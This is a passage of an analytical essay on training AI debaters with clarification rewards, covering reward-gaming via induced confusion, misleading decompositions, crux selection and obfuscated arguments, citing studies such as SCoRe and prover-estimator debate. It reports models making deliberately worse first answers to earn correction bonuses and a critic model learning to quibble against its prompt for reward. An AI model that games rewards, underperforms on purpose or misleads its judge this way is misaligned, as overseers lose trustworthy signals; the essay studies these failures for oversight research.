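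More sophisticated versions of the method leave the developer with the same choice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives ways to convert a wide range of added rewards into a form that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A developer could apply such a conversion to KL divergence, and A would no longer gain from loops. But the guarantee holds because the converted reward gives no reason to prefer one course of action to another.

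The potential could be based on something other than entropy. Forbes and colleagues allow it to depend on almost any variable, and they describe earlier work that based it on an agent's beliefs. A developer could use the judge's score on a set of cases that require distinguishing the two senses of "exploit". With the final potential left in, A would be rewarded for the improvement in that score over the whole debate, and would gain nothing by confusing the judge along the way. Shaping only ensures that the reward doesn't depend on the route to the final state. Whether that state is worth rewarding depends on how well the test cases measure the judge's understanding.

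### Confusion created before the baseline

The cancellation also depends on recording the baseline at the right time. Suppose the developer asks for the judge's first credence after the opening statements, which might seem reasonable because the judge then knows what the debate is about. A uses its opening statement to blur the two senses of "exploit", and the judge reports 0.50 as the baseline. A then separates the senses, the judge returns to 0.90, and A earns 0.531 bits under both KL divergence and the fall in entropy. The judge's earlier fall of 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, would have cancelled this gain, but it happened before the baseline was recorded.

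Recording the judge's baseline credence before either debater speaks prevents this, but there are other ways to create confusion. If a copy of the debater model wrote the background briefing or worded the question, the judge may be confused before reporting any credence. A judge who hears many debates can also carry confusion from one to the next. A speech about surrogacy that blurs the meaning of "exploit" loses the debater little reward if the judge's view on surrogacy doesn't depend on that word, and the judge then starts the later kidney debate at 0.50. Ordinary training would not directly encourage this last trick, because it credits a speech only with rewards from the same debate. A model that planned across debates could still use it, and so could two debaters who staged a misunderstanding between them.

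The safest baseline is therefore the judge's answer to a neutrally worded question, given before the judge reads anything a debater could have influenced. This baseline is harder to get when the debater is also the best available source of background information.

### Rewarding a model for improving on its own first answer

Some methods for training language models let the model control the baseline against which its improvement is measured. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, which teaches a model to correct its own mistakes. The model answers a mathematics or coding problem, reads a standard notice that there might be an error, and answers again. Under ordinary training, models learned to give their best answer first and then leave it unchanged. To encourage revision, SCoRe adds a bonus for improving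 on the first answer.

Each answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With r₁ and r₂ as the points for the two answers, the second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α is 10. This gives the following totals:

| First answer | Second answer | Points for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
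| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Judging by the totals, a model that knows the right answer would score higher by getting it wrong on purpose and then correcting it. This would be worthwhile even if it corrected only one deliberate mistake in five, since 11 × 0.2 is 2.2.

The model can gain from deliberate mistakes because the bonus measures the change from the first answer, which the model writes itself. If counting started from a blank page instead, so that the model also earned 10 points for getting the first answer right, then right followed by right would be worth 12 points and wrong followed by right would still be worth 11. Deliberate mistakes would no longer be worthwhile, but the bonus would also stop serving its purpose, which was to favour correction over getting the answer right the first time.

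SCoRe avoids the problem differently, by crediting each answer only with the reward that immediately follows it. A deliberately wrong first answer loses 1 point, and none of the 11 points that come later count in its favour. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, first answers to mathematics problems improved from 52.6% correct to 60.0%, and second answers from 41.4% to 64.4%. First answers were also 60.0% correct after training without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't seem to have encouraged worse ones. On coding problems, first answers fell from 53.7% correct to 52.4%, a difference of only about two problems.

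They also tried giving the first answer some credit for later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.8, and the model still learned not to change its first answer. In that run, however, α was only 1, so the model had no incentive to make a deliberate mistake and then correct it. Doing so would have credited the first answer with 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for two right answers. With α at 10, the deliberate mistake would have earned 8.8 points and two right answers still 1.8.

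Crediting each speech only with its immediate effect would also help in a debate if the developer measured that effect by the fall in entropy. A's blurring speech would lose 0.531 bits, and the later gain would not make up for it. Under KL divergence the rule would not help, because the blurring speech gains 0.737 bits by itself. But good speakers often raise a difficulty in one speech in order to resolve it in the next, and the entropy version of the rule would penalize the first of those speeches.

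### A report of deliberately worse first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report having seen a model exploit this kind of reward. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, then rule on whether the objection is right and give a final answer. They note that a model rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer can exploit the reward by making that answer worse, so that there is always something to correct. They write that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they give no rate and no example. Their report supports the claim that training can produce the behaviour, but doesn't show how readily it does so.

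The reward in the published results gives a model little reason to make a deliberate mistake, because the first answer is worth a full point by itself. A right first answer, a correct ruling and a right final answer together earn 2.4 points. A model that starts with a wrong answer earns 1.4 if it corrects itself by accepting a right objection. At best it can match the 2.4 points for an honest answer, and only if the objection is also wrong and the model still finds the right answer.

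Abbasloo and Cheng also found that first answers did not get worse under their method when they compared models at the same stage of training. They treat this only as a control, since first answers improved in every version they trained. A comparison with a model trained only on accuracy is more informative, because a model that held back on its first answers should get fewer of them right. On nine benchmarks, the version of Qwen3-8B trained to argue with itself got 55.6% of first answers right, compared with 54.1% for the version trained only on accuracy. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%.

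Another check tested whether models copied the objection. When the reward covered only the first answer, the final answer matched the objection 69% of the time. When it also covered the ruling, the match rate fell to between 39% and 42%. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model that rejected every objection would pass all of these checks. Their reward therefore includes a separate penalty for rejecting a correct one.

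They also trained both models with SCoRe, again with α at 10. First answers improved on the original models', from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. The Gemma score is about four points below what the other training methods achieved. That might be due to weaker pressure to answer well the first time, but SCoRe is also designed to keep first answers close to the original model's during the first half of training.

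All of these checks compare the first answer with an answer key. For the kidney question, a developer would have to find out whether A had made the judge's understanding worse. The judge's credence doesn't show that, because it could drop from 0.90 to 0.50 whether A had confused a sound view or exposed a weak one.

### Can anyone confuse a rational judge on average?

Theory gives good reason to doubt that A's trick could keep working. If the judge updates by Bayes' rule and knows how A behaves, A cannot make the judge more uncertain on average.

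Such a judge's expected credence after a speech must equal the credence before it. If the judge is at 0.90 and a speech might lower this to 0.50, it must also be possible for the speech to raise it. Since credence can't exceed 1, the judge can fall to 0.50 at most one time in five, and only if the speech produces complete certainty the other four times (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90). Even then, average entropy falls from 0.469 bits to 0.2. It also falls for any other set of outcomes, because entropy is a concave function of credence, so spreading credence out around the same average can only lower average entropy. If A gives its blurring speech in every debate, regardless of the truth, the speech carries no information and a judge who knows this stays at 0.90.

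The argument also limits what A can earn under KL divergence. For a Bayesian judge, the average KL reward for a speech equals the average fall in entropy, and the average falls over a whole debate can't add up to more than the judge's starting entropy. If the judge starts at 0.90, A can earn at most 0.469 bits per debate on average, however many speeches it makes. If a debater regularly earns 1.268 bits, the judge must not fit the theory.

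Real judges depart from it in several ways, one of which is that they don't know the debater's strategy. During training the strategy changes with every update, while the judge may be a fixed model or a person who has seen only a few debates. A judge who kept learning would eventually recognize the trick with "exploit", but by then A could have moved on to another word.

Bayes' rule also assumes that the judge never loses track of what a claim means. A's blurring speech contains no new evidence about kidney sales. It works because the judge fails to notice that a word has changed meaning halfway through an argument. A perfect Bayesian would spot the switch at once, because it sees every logical consequence of what it believes, but people and language models often miss it.

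Finally, judges may give way to an objection for reasons unrelated to its quality. Abbasloo and Cheng had models answer 327 questions, showed them objections from 17 sources, and asked for a final answer. Qwen3-8B's final answer was right only 53.3% of the time when its first answer was right and the objection was wrong, but 84.1% of the time when its first answer was wrong and the objection was right. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%, which Abbasloo and Cheng call "close to unconditional surrender".

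Listening to objections could make a model less accurate. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right on 68.2% of the questions, but its accuracy fell to 50.6% after it heard objections from Gemini-3.8-flash. A Bayesian reasoner that knew how reliable the objections were would not lose accuracy on average by hearing them, because it could ignore them.

These were fairly small models defending their own answers to questions with an answer key, so we can't infer from the figures how often a judge in a moral debate would fall for an equivocation. The weakness varies between models. Qwen3-14B abandoned a right answer on only 1.8% of test questions, even before any special training. Training can also reduce the weakness. After learning to argue with itself, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against wrong objections 88.9% of the time. However, it also became less willing to accept right objections, and reached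 the right answer in 53.3% of those cases instead of 84.1%. This training relied on an answer key too, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether it could work without one.

### Confusion that was there all along

A debater can leave a judge confused without doing anything wrong. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy is sure that doubling the length of the sides will work. Socrates gets him to see that this makes the area four times as large, and after another wrong guess the boy admits that he doesn't know. Meno agrees that the boy is better off than when he was confidently wrong, because now he will want to find out. With further questions from Socrates, the boy works out that the diagonal of the old square is the side of the new one.

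Suppose the boy's credence that doubling the sides doubles the area starts at 0.90, falls to 0.50 when his first attempt fails, and ends at 0.10. Scoring each speech separately gives Socrates 0.737 + 0.531 = 1.268 bits under KL divergence and zero under the fall in entropy. A's trick with "exploit" earns the same totals.

An answer key would separate the two cases in geometry, because the boy replaces a false belief with a true one. The cases can be harder to tell apart when the question is moral. Imagine a judge who is 0.90 confident that kidney sales are exploitative and should be banned, but who has never thought about what "exploitative" means. A asks whether a factory exploits its workers by paying low wages, and then whether a lender exploits a desperate borrower by charging high interest. The judge notices that their answers conflict and drops to 0.50. A then separates the two senses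 of the word, and the judge decides that unfair advantage was the real worry and returns to 0.90. The credences are the same as in the original trick, even though this judge has learned something.

In the original case, the judge could already tell the factory from the lender before A spoke, and lost that ability for the length of one speech. In the new case, the judge couldn't tell them apart at the start but can by the end. A developer could test for this difference by having the judge sort ten such cases before the debate and again afterwards. A judge who goes from sorting four consistently to sorting eight has gained something, while one who sorts eight consistently both times has not. The developer can check consistency without settling what exploitation really is, though a consistent judge may still be wrong.

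Some situations fall in between. A judge might sort all ten cases well when left alone but still be misled by a speaker who blurs the two senses. If A confuses this judge and then explains how, the judge may be able to resist the next person who tries it. This benefit is real but smaller than 1.268 bits would suggest, and A could have provided it by explaining the two senses without confusing the judge first.

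Penalties for causing confusion also discourage debaters from exposing confusion that already exists, as several of Plato's dialogues do when they end with nobody able to define the term under discussion. Suppose a debater shows the judge that the judge has no clear meaning for "exploitation", and the debate ends with the judge at 0.50. A debater rewarded for reducing entropy then loses 0.531 bits. The judge may still be better off, because their earlier confidence rested on a word they couldn't explain.

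## Decompositions that are clear but wrong

A debater can also mislead a judge by dividing the question into parts that the judge finds easy to understand, even though the division itself is wrong. A decomposition consists of a division into sub-questions and a rule for combining their answers.

Dividing a hard question is often the best way to make it easier. Few people can weigh everything about kidney sales at once, but most could form a view on whether the surgery would be safe. Debaters trained on a clarification reward will probably learn to divide questions often, so it matters which divisions earn the reward. A sound decomposition meets four conditions:

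- The parts cover everything that the answer depends on.
- No consideration counts twice without the judge noticing.
- Each term keeps the same meaning throughout.
- The rule for combining the answers is the right one.

Suppose A divides the kidney question into whether a legal market would raise the number of transplants, whether the surgery would be safe for sellers, and whether sellers would get a fair price. Discussing these questions raises the judge's credence in favour of legal sales from 0.50 to 0.90. But the judge also thinks there is a 40% chance that the objection to treating a body as merchandise is decisive by itself. If this objection is independent of the rest, including it would lower the credence to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If the reward is the fall in the entropy of the judge's credence, A earns 0.531 bits by leaving the objection out and would earn only 0.005 by including it.

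A debater can gain just as much from overlapping objections. B might object that poverty would push people into selling, that buyers would take advantage of their need, and that consent given out of need is not free. These are nearly the same objection. Suppose it should move the judge's odds from 1:1 to 1:3 against legal sales, a credence of 0.25. If the judge counts it three times, the odds become 1:27, a credence of 0.036, and B's reward rises from 0.189 bits to 0.778.

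A term can also change meaning between the parts of a decomposition. A asks whether sellers would consent, meaning that they would hear about the risks and sign a form, and the judge gives this a probability of 0.95. A then argues that a sale wrongs nobody if the seller consents. That is plausible only if consent also means acting without pressure, and the judge would have given sellers consenting in that sense a probability of 0.50. A is rewarded here for leaving the two senses of "consent" unseparated, unlike in the "exploit" example, where it was rewarded for going back to separate two senses of a word.

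### One set of answers, several verdicts

The rule for combining answers is the easiest part of a decomposition to overlook. Suppose B argues that the law should allow kidney sales only if five conditions hold: sellers understand the risks, they can freely refuse, the surgery and aftercare are safe, the price is fair, and kidneys go to the patients who need them most. The judge gives each condition a probability of 0.80.

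If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. If they instead depend on a single fact, such as whether the state enforces its own rules, they would all hold or all fail together, and the chance would be 0.80. The chance could also be zero. Each condition fails 20% of the time, so if no two ever failed together, one of the five would always fail.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a competent regulator, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding with one and a 35% chance without one. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.80, but the chance that all five hold is now 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or 0.58.

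B may also be wrong that all five conditions are necessary. People often trade moral considerations off against each other, and this judge might accept a somewhat unfair price if the other four conditions were met. If any four are enough, the probability is 0.74 even when the conditions are independent.

| How the five answers combine | Credence that the law should allow sales |
|---|---|
| All five needed, independent | 0.33 |
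| All five needed, linked through a regulator | 0.58 |
| Any four enough, independent | 0.74 |
| All five needed, stand or fall together | 0.80 |

Given the same answers to the sub-questions, a judge who votes yes at any credence above 0.50 would vote no under the first rule and yes under the other three. B only has to present the conditions as a checklist and let the judge multiply, without disputing any of the answers.

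A reward for certainty also encourages B to lengthen the checklist. If the judge starts at 0.50, B earns 0.087 bits for five independent conditions at 0.80 each. Ten such conditions lower the judge's credence to 0.11 and earn B 0.508 bits, and twenty lower it to 0.01 and earn 0.909. The judge should be that pessimistic if all twenty are separate and necessary, but if B reached twenty by rewording the first five, the judge learns nothing from the other fifteen.

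A can use the same method in the other direction. It could offer five reasons, each enough on its own to justify legal sales. Suppose the judge thinks each has a 20% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 0.67 if they are independent, but only 0.20 if either all of them are sound or none are.

### What people miss in a list of parts

Judges may not notice when a decomposition leaves something out, since people often miss such omissions even in fields they know well. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published a study of fault trees, diagrams that break down the ways something can fail. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the full tree and estimated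 how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three branches. The second group should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but it assigned only some of them there.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people don't fully allow for causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. A judge who fails to think of the missing causes could list some before seeing the debater's division, but a judge who trusts the debater too much needs a warning. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,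 people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but they still didn't fully allow for what was missing.

The opposite effect, in which naming a possibility makes it seem more likely, is central to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994). Its main idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

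P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Spelling out the cases a description covers, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can increase its support. If H and A each have a support of 1, the judged probability of H is 0.50. If listing the ways H could happen raises its support to 1.5, the probability rises to 0.60, although H still covers the same cases. If listing the cases under A raised A's support to 1.5 instead, the probability of H would fall to 0.40.

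*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors and medical students. In one test, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two other conditions. "None of the above" on the short list covered the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long one. But on average, doctors with the short list gave it 50%, while those with the long list gave the equivalent items 69% in total. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

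In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital alive but dying within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than ten. The outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the average estimates should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 164%. The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students gave survival in hospital a 78% chance and death in hospital a 21% chance.

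Unpacking also changed what students said they would do. Two groups read about a patient with a fever and a headache. The first group also read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and the second read the same sentence with four more serious conditions added. In the first group, 20% chose a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second.

A debater could use this effect by unpacking only one side of the question. B might list ways a legal market could go wrong, such as brokers keeping the money, relatives putting pressure on sellers, and clinics skipping the aftercare. If the benefits appear only as "more transplants", harm will seem more likely than if B had just said "harm". Many of these harms may be real possibilities that the judge had forgotten, so listing them can also be honest and useful. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories to reduce overconfidence,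 provided that people compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A judge should be suspicious when a debater describes one side in much more detail than the other.

Unpacking can sometimes lower a judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students in Britain and the United States about a happy child who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets, and others how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, estimates for the plain description averaged 56.2%. Adding an untypical example lowered the average to 44.6%, while adding typical ones, such as tarantulas, barely changed it (57.3%). These averages come from only seven questions, but they suggest that B's list would work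 best with harms that the judge finds believable, and that A could make harm seem less likely by listing far-fetched ones, such as gangs kidnapping people for their kidneys.

In all of these studies, people answered questions about facts. Estimating how likely a market is to cause harm is similar, but a judge's confidence in a moral verdict may behave differently. The studies also don't show to what extent a language model acting as judge would have the same weakness.

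### Why a tidy division ends the search

A judge who kept looking might find a missing part, but Nguyen warned that a feeling of clarity can make people stop too early. Each step of Nguyen's argument applies to decompositions.

The argument starts from the premise that people have too little time to settle most practical questions completely, so they need some quick sign that they have thought enough. This is hard to dispute for voters or shoppers, but it applies less strictly to a debate judge, because a developer can fix the debate's length in advance and have the judge hear all of it, however clear the matter seems after the first speech. The judge still decides what to pay attention to, though.

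The next premise is that people use the feeling of clarity as one such sign, and confusion as a sign to go on. Nguyen supports this with research on mental ease, which found that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. That research is about accepting a statement, which isn't quite the same as ending an inquiry. Nguyen calls the premise a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and acknowledges that readers may doubt that anyone would end an important inquiry just because an idea was easy to process.

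The feeling of clarity must also be able to occur without understanding. Nguyen thinks this will always be possible, because checking that we fully understand something would take an exhaustive investigation. We rely on the feeling as a quick sign of understanding to avoid that work.

Finally, someone must be able to produce the feeling of understanding on purpose. When people understand something, facts that seemed unrelated fit together, and afterwards they can easily sort new cases, explain them and tell others about them. A system of thought that provides these experiences will feel like understanding whether or not it is accurate. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy has an advantage, because they can choose whichever system produces the feeling most strongly.

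Nguyen's example closely resembles a decomposition. A university where Nguyen once worked coded students' test scores as evidence for "learning outcomes" such as critical thinking and moral reflection. A database linked the outcomes of each class to those of the department, then to those of the university, and finally to "core values" such as community. Anyone entering a batch of scores could see exactly how they were supposed to support the university's mission. Every link was explicit, which made it easy to forget to ask whether multiple-choice tests measure any of those outcomes.

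B's five conditions would give the judge a similar experience. Each new fact about kidney markets would fit under one of the conditions, and the judge could explain the verdict in one sentence. Nothing would draw the judge's attention to the rule for combining the answers.

Judges in moral debates would have little chance to learn which decompositions had misled them. Nguyen cites research by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that mental ease is a good guide to truth where true statements outnumber false ones, and that people can change how they use it. So if clarity kept misleading judges, they should come to trust it less. But Nguyen replies that this works only where errors become obvious. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall down, but morality has no such test.

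Another difficulty is that people need a signal to stop inquiring. Elder (2026), in a talk responding to Nguyen, points out that such a signal is useful to people overwhelmed by information. A judge who distrusted every clear explanation would never reach a verdict. Nguyen proposes only that people learn to be suspicious of ideas that explain everything with too little effort, as they have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious. That might help a judge in a single debate. In training, however, a suspicious judge would also penalise some honest arguments for being clear, and debaters could learn to make their arguments just rough enough to avoid suspicion.

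### Errors that nobody can locate

In all the examples so far, a patient judge or an alert opponent could have found the mistake. *Debate update*, a 2020 online post by Barnes and Christiano, describes a harder case. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

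The problem matters because supervising advanced AI may depend on decomposition. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI may reach an answer through reasoning that is short in its own terms but too long for even the AI to write out in a form a human could check. Recursive debate avoids writing it all out. Debater A splits its claim into parts, debater B picks the part it thinks is false, and A splits that part again. After enough rounds, they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, but the method works only if B knows which part to pick.

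*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Barnes. A claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. A splits the claim into, say, 1,000 parts, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. The ranges together run up to the number's square root, so exactly one part is false. B can quickly run a test that proves the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take far longer than either debater has. If B picks a part at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, and otherwise A gets to defend a true statement.

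The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments, because some true conclusions need them, and an honest argument with 1,000 true parts would look the same as a flawed one. A long argument can also be wrong even when each part seems nearly certain. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

Moral philosophers often face a similar problem when an argument goes from premises that all seem plausible to a conclusion that seems monstrous, and people who reject the conclusion can't agree on which premise is false. In the large number example, B at least has a quick test that proves something is wrong. In a moral debate, the only equivalent is the judge's feeling that the conclusion can't be right, and sometimes the argument ought to change that feeling.

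In prover-estimator debate, A (the prover) still splits the claim into parts, but B (the estimator) gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. A then picks the part where it thinks B's estimate is most wrong, and the debate continues on that part. A earns a reward by showing that the estimates are wrong, and B by making them accurate.

In the example, B can give each of the 1,000 parts a probability of 0.999. This is consistent with being sure that the number is not prime, because 1,000 parts that each have a 0.001 chance of being false contain one false part on average. A can't easily show that any of these estimates is wrong, since it doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their answer on this idea, which is known as computational indistinguishability. If no feasible calculation can separate the false part from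 the true ones, A can't exploit B's failure to do so. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B's estimate is still off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, or one in a million for 1,000 parts.

The guarantee depends on a stability assumption. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises it as the requirement that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not drastically change the answer to the main claim. The argument about the large number fails this condition, because raising every estimate from 0.999 to 1 would turn a certainly false claim into a certainly true one. The protocol therefore keeps A from winning with such an argument, but an honest debater can't rely on one either and has to find a more robust argument, such as one in which most of the parts could support the conclusion without the others.

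Shorter moral arguments come closer to being stable, but not very close. If B's five conditions are independent and the judge's estimate for each could be off by 0.05 either way, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44. The protocol also assumes that someone can reliably check the simplest claims at the end. A medical database might be enough to check "the surgery has a low death rate". But the only check on "a fair price does not make up for the loss of a kidney" is the judge's own moral opinion, so the guarantee would at best be relative to that opinion.

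Guan and Hou tried to train language models under this protocol. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, about passages that were often several thousand words long. One copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, acted as the prover and another as the estimator, while larger commercial models checked the final claims. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers.

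Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gives no information about which claims are true, and it gets the same moderate penalty whether a claim is true or false.

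Guan and Hou also report in their abstract that agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the detailed results don't support this, because the prover hardly changed during training. They acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation and used only shallow debates, and they do not consider their results a refutation of the theory. They do argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but that is hard to establish with models this small and only 120 rounds of training for the largest.

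The experiment is more relevant to decompositions than to hidden errors. The training did not directly reward the prover for dividing claims well, so the prover could produce redundant or irrelevant sub-claims. A developer who trains debaters on a clarification reward could have the same problem, but on a moral question there would be no answer key to reveal it.

### When leaving something out is fair

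No decomposition of the kidney question could include everything, and trying to include everything would make it useless. Nguyen notes that the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends models that contain idealisations and even untruths, because they can help people understand the world. On this view, choosing such models in order to get the world right overall keeps them from being misleading.

By that standard, treating the five conditions as independent is acceptable when the links between them are weak and the true figure is, say, 0.35, because 0.33 is a good approximation and much easier to work out. If the true figure is 0.58, the same shortcut changes the vote. What can be left out also depends on the purpose. The details of enforcement may make no difference to a judge who only has to vote, but a legislator writing the rules may need them most.

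A debater is gaming its reward when it leaves out something that would have changed what the judge concludes or does, and earns the reward anyway. Over many debates, an honest debater will omit minor considerations whether or not they raise doubts, while one that games a reward for certainty will mostly omit those that do.

An omission is less likely to mislead the judge if the debater admits it, but a general disclaimer is unlikely to be enough. The mechanics' shortened tree still had a branch for "all other problems", and the Stanford doctors' short list still had "none of the above", but both groups gave too little weight to the possibilities those labels covered. A judge who hears that "other considerations may also apply" will probably do the same, so an honest debater should name the most important things it has left out.

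## Naming a crux that suits one's own side

A debater can tell the judge that only one part of a question matters, instead of dividing the question up. If that is true, the judge learns a lot from one sentence. But the debater chooses which part to name, and it may gain more by naming the wrong one.

### How a double crux is meant to work

The idea of a crux comes from a technique that Sabien's *Double Crux* describes in the version taught at workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a double crux, which must be something they also disagree about. They begin by defining their terms and choosing specific test cases. Each then lists the beliefs their view rests on, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate, they imagine it turning out true, then false, and check whether they would change their minds. If not, they look for another.

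The two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the claim. In the kidney case, both might accept that the law should allow sales if poor sellers can freely refuse, and ban sales if they can't. They can then investigate whether poor sellers can freely refuse instead of arguing about the law.

This works because people know the structure of their own beliefs better than anyone else does, and here they have a reason to reveal it. Sabien contrasts this with arguing to win, where someone might hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others.

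An AI debater, by contrast, argues for an assigned side, so it may have no view of its own to report, and the crux worth finding is the judge's. The debater has to guess what the judge's view rests on, and it may have a stake in the guess it gives the judge. Rewarding only clarification would remove that stake, but a developer will probably also keep some reward for winning, since otherwise neither debater has much reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case.

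Instructions alone are unlikely to keep such a debater honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic that learned to attack another model's solutions in front of a judge. The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose when the other model's reward fell. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A prompt that matched the reward led to the same behaviour. The quibbles seldom swayed most of the judge's verdicts, but they brought a small reward often enough that the critic kept making them. A debater told to name the judge's true crux would probably also drift towards whichever crux was rewarded most.

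### Whether a view depends on one question

The main objection to double crux is that views on contested questions seldom depend on one consideration. A judge might be 0.80 confident (odds of 4 to 1) that the law should ban kidney sales. If all of that confidence comes from the belief that poor sellers can't refuse, giving up the belief takes the judge back to 0.50. If it comes from eight independent considerations of equal weight, giving up any one of them only lowers it to 0.77, so the judge has no crux. Double cruxes are rarer still, because both people must have the same crux.

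Credences can sometimes show that a supposed crux isn't one. If a claim is a crux in the strict sense, someone who gave it up would also give up the main claim, so the main claim can't be more probable than the crux. A judge who is 0.90 confident that the law should ban sales, but only 0.60 confident that poor sellers can't refuse, must have other reasons for wanting a ban.

Defenders of the technique reply that many considerations can depend on one background assumption. A judge might worry about dishonest brokers, poor aftercare and unfair prices because they assume nobody would enforce the rules. Evidence of a competent regulator would weaken all three worries. Defenders also treat cruxes as a matter of degree, so they think a sub-question is worth finding if it would move the judge from 0.80 to 0.65, even though the verdict would stay the same. People who teach the technique also say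 double cruxes turn up far more often than newcomers expect. That is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop to look for cruxes may be quick to report one. The other two replies seem right to me, but they also make it easier to defend almost any choice of crux.

A long attempt to find cruxes in a real dispute turned up only small ones. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued, and proposed questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts the most. The worried group's median forecast went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous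 abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups mostly had different cruxes. The worried group's top questions were about research on aligning AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The 5% can't be applied to kidney sales, because the 2030 deadline excluded evidence that would take longer to arrive, and because the groups were disagreeing about a forecast rather than a moral question. But the study does show that capable people can spend weeks looking for a shared crux without finding a large one.

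Disputes can also make progress without a crux. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. A debater who helped a judge in this way would have no single crux to name.

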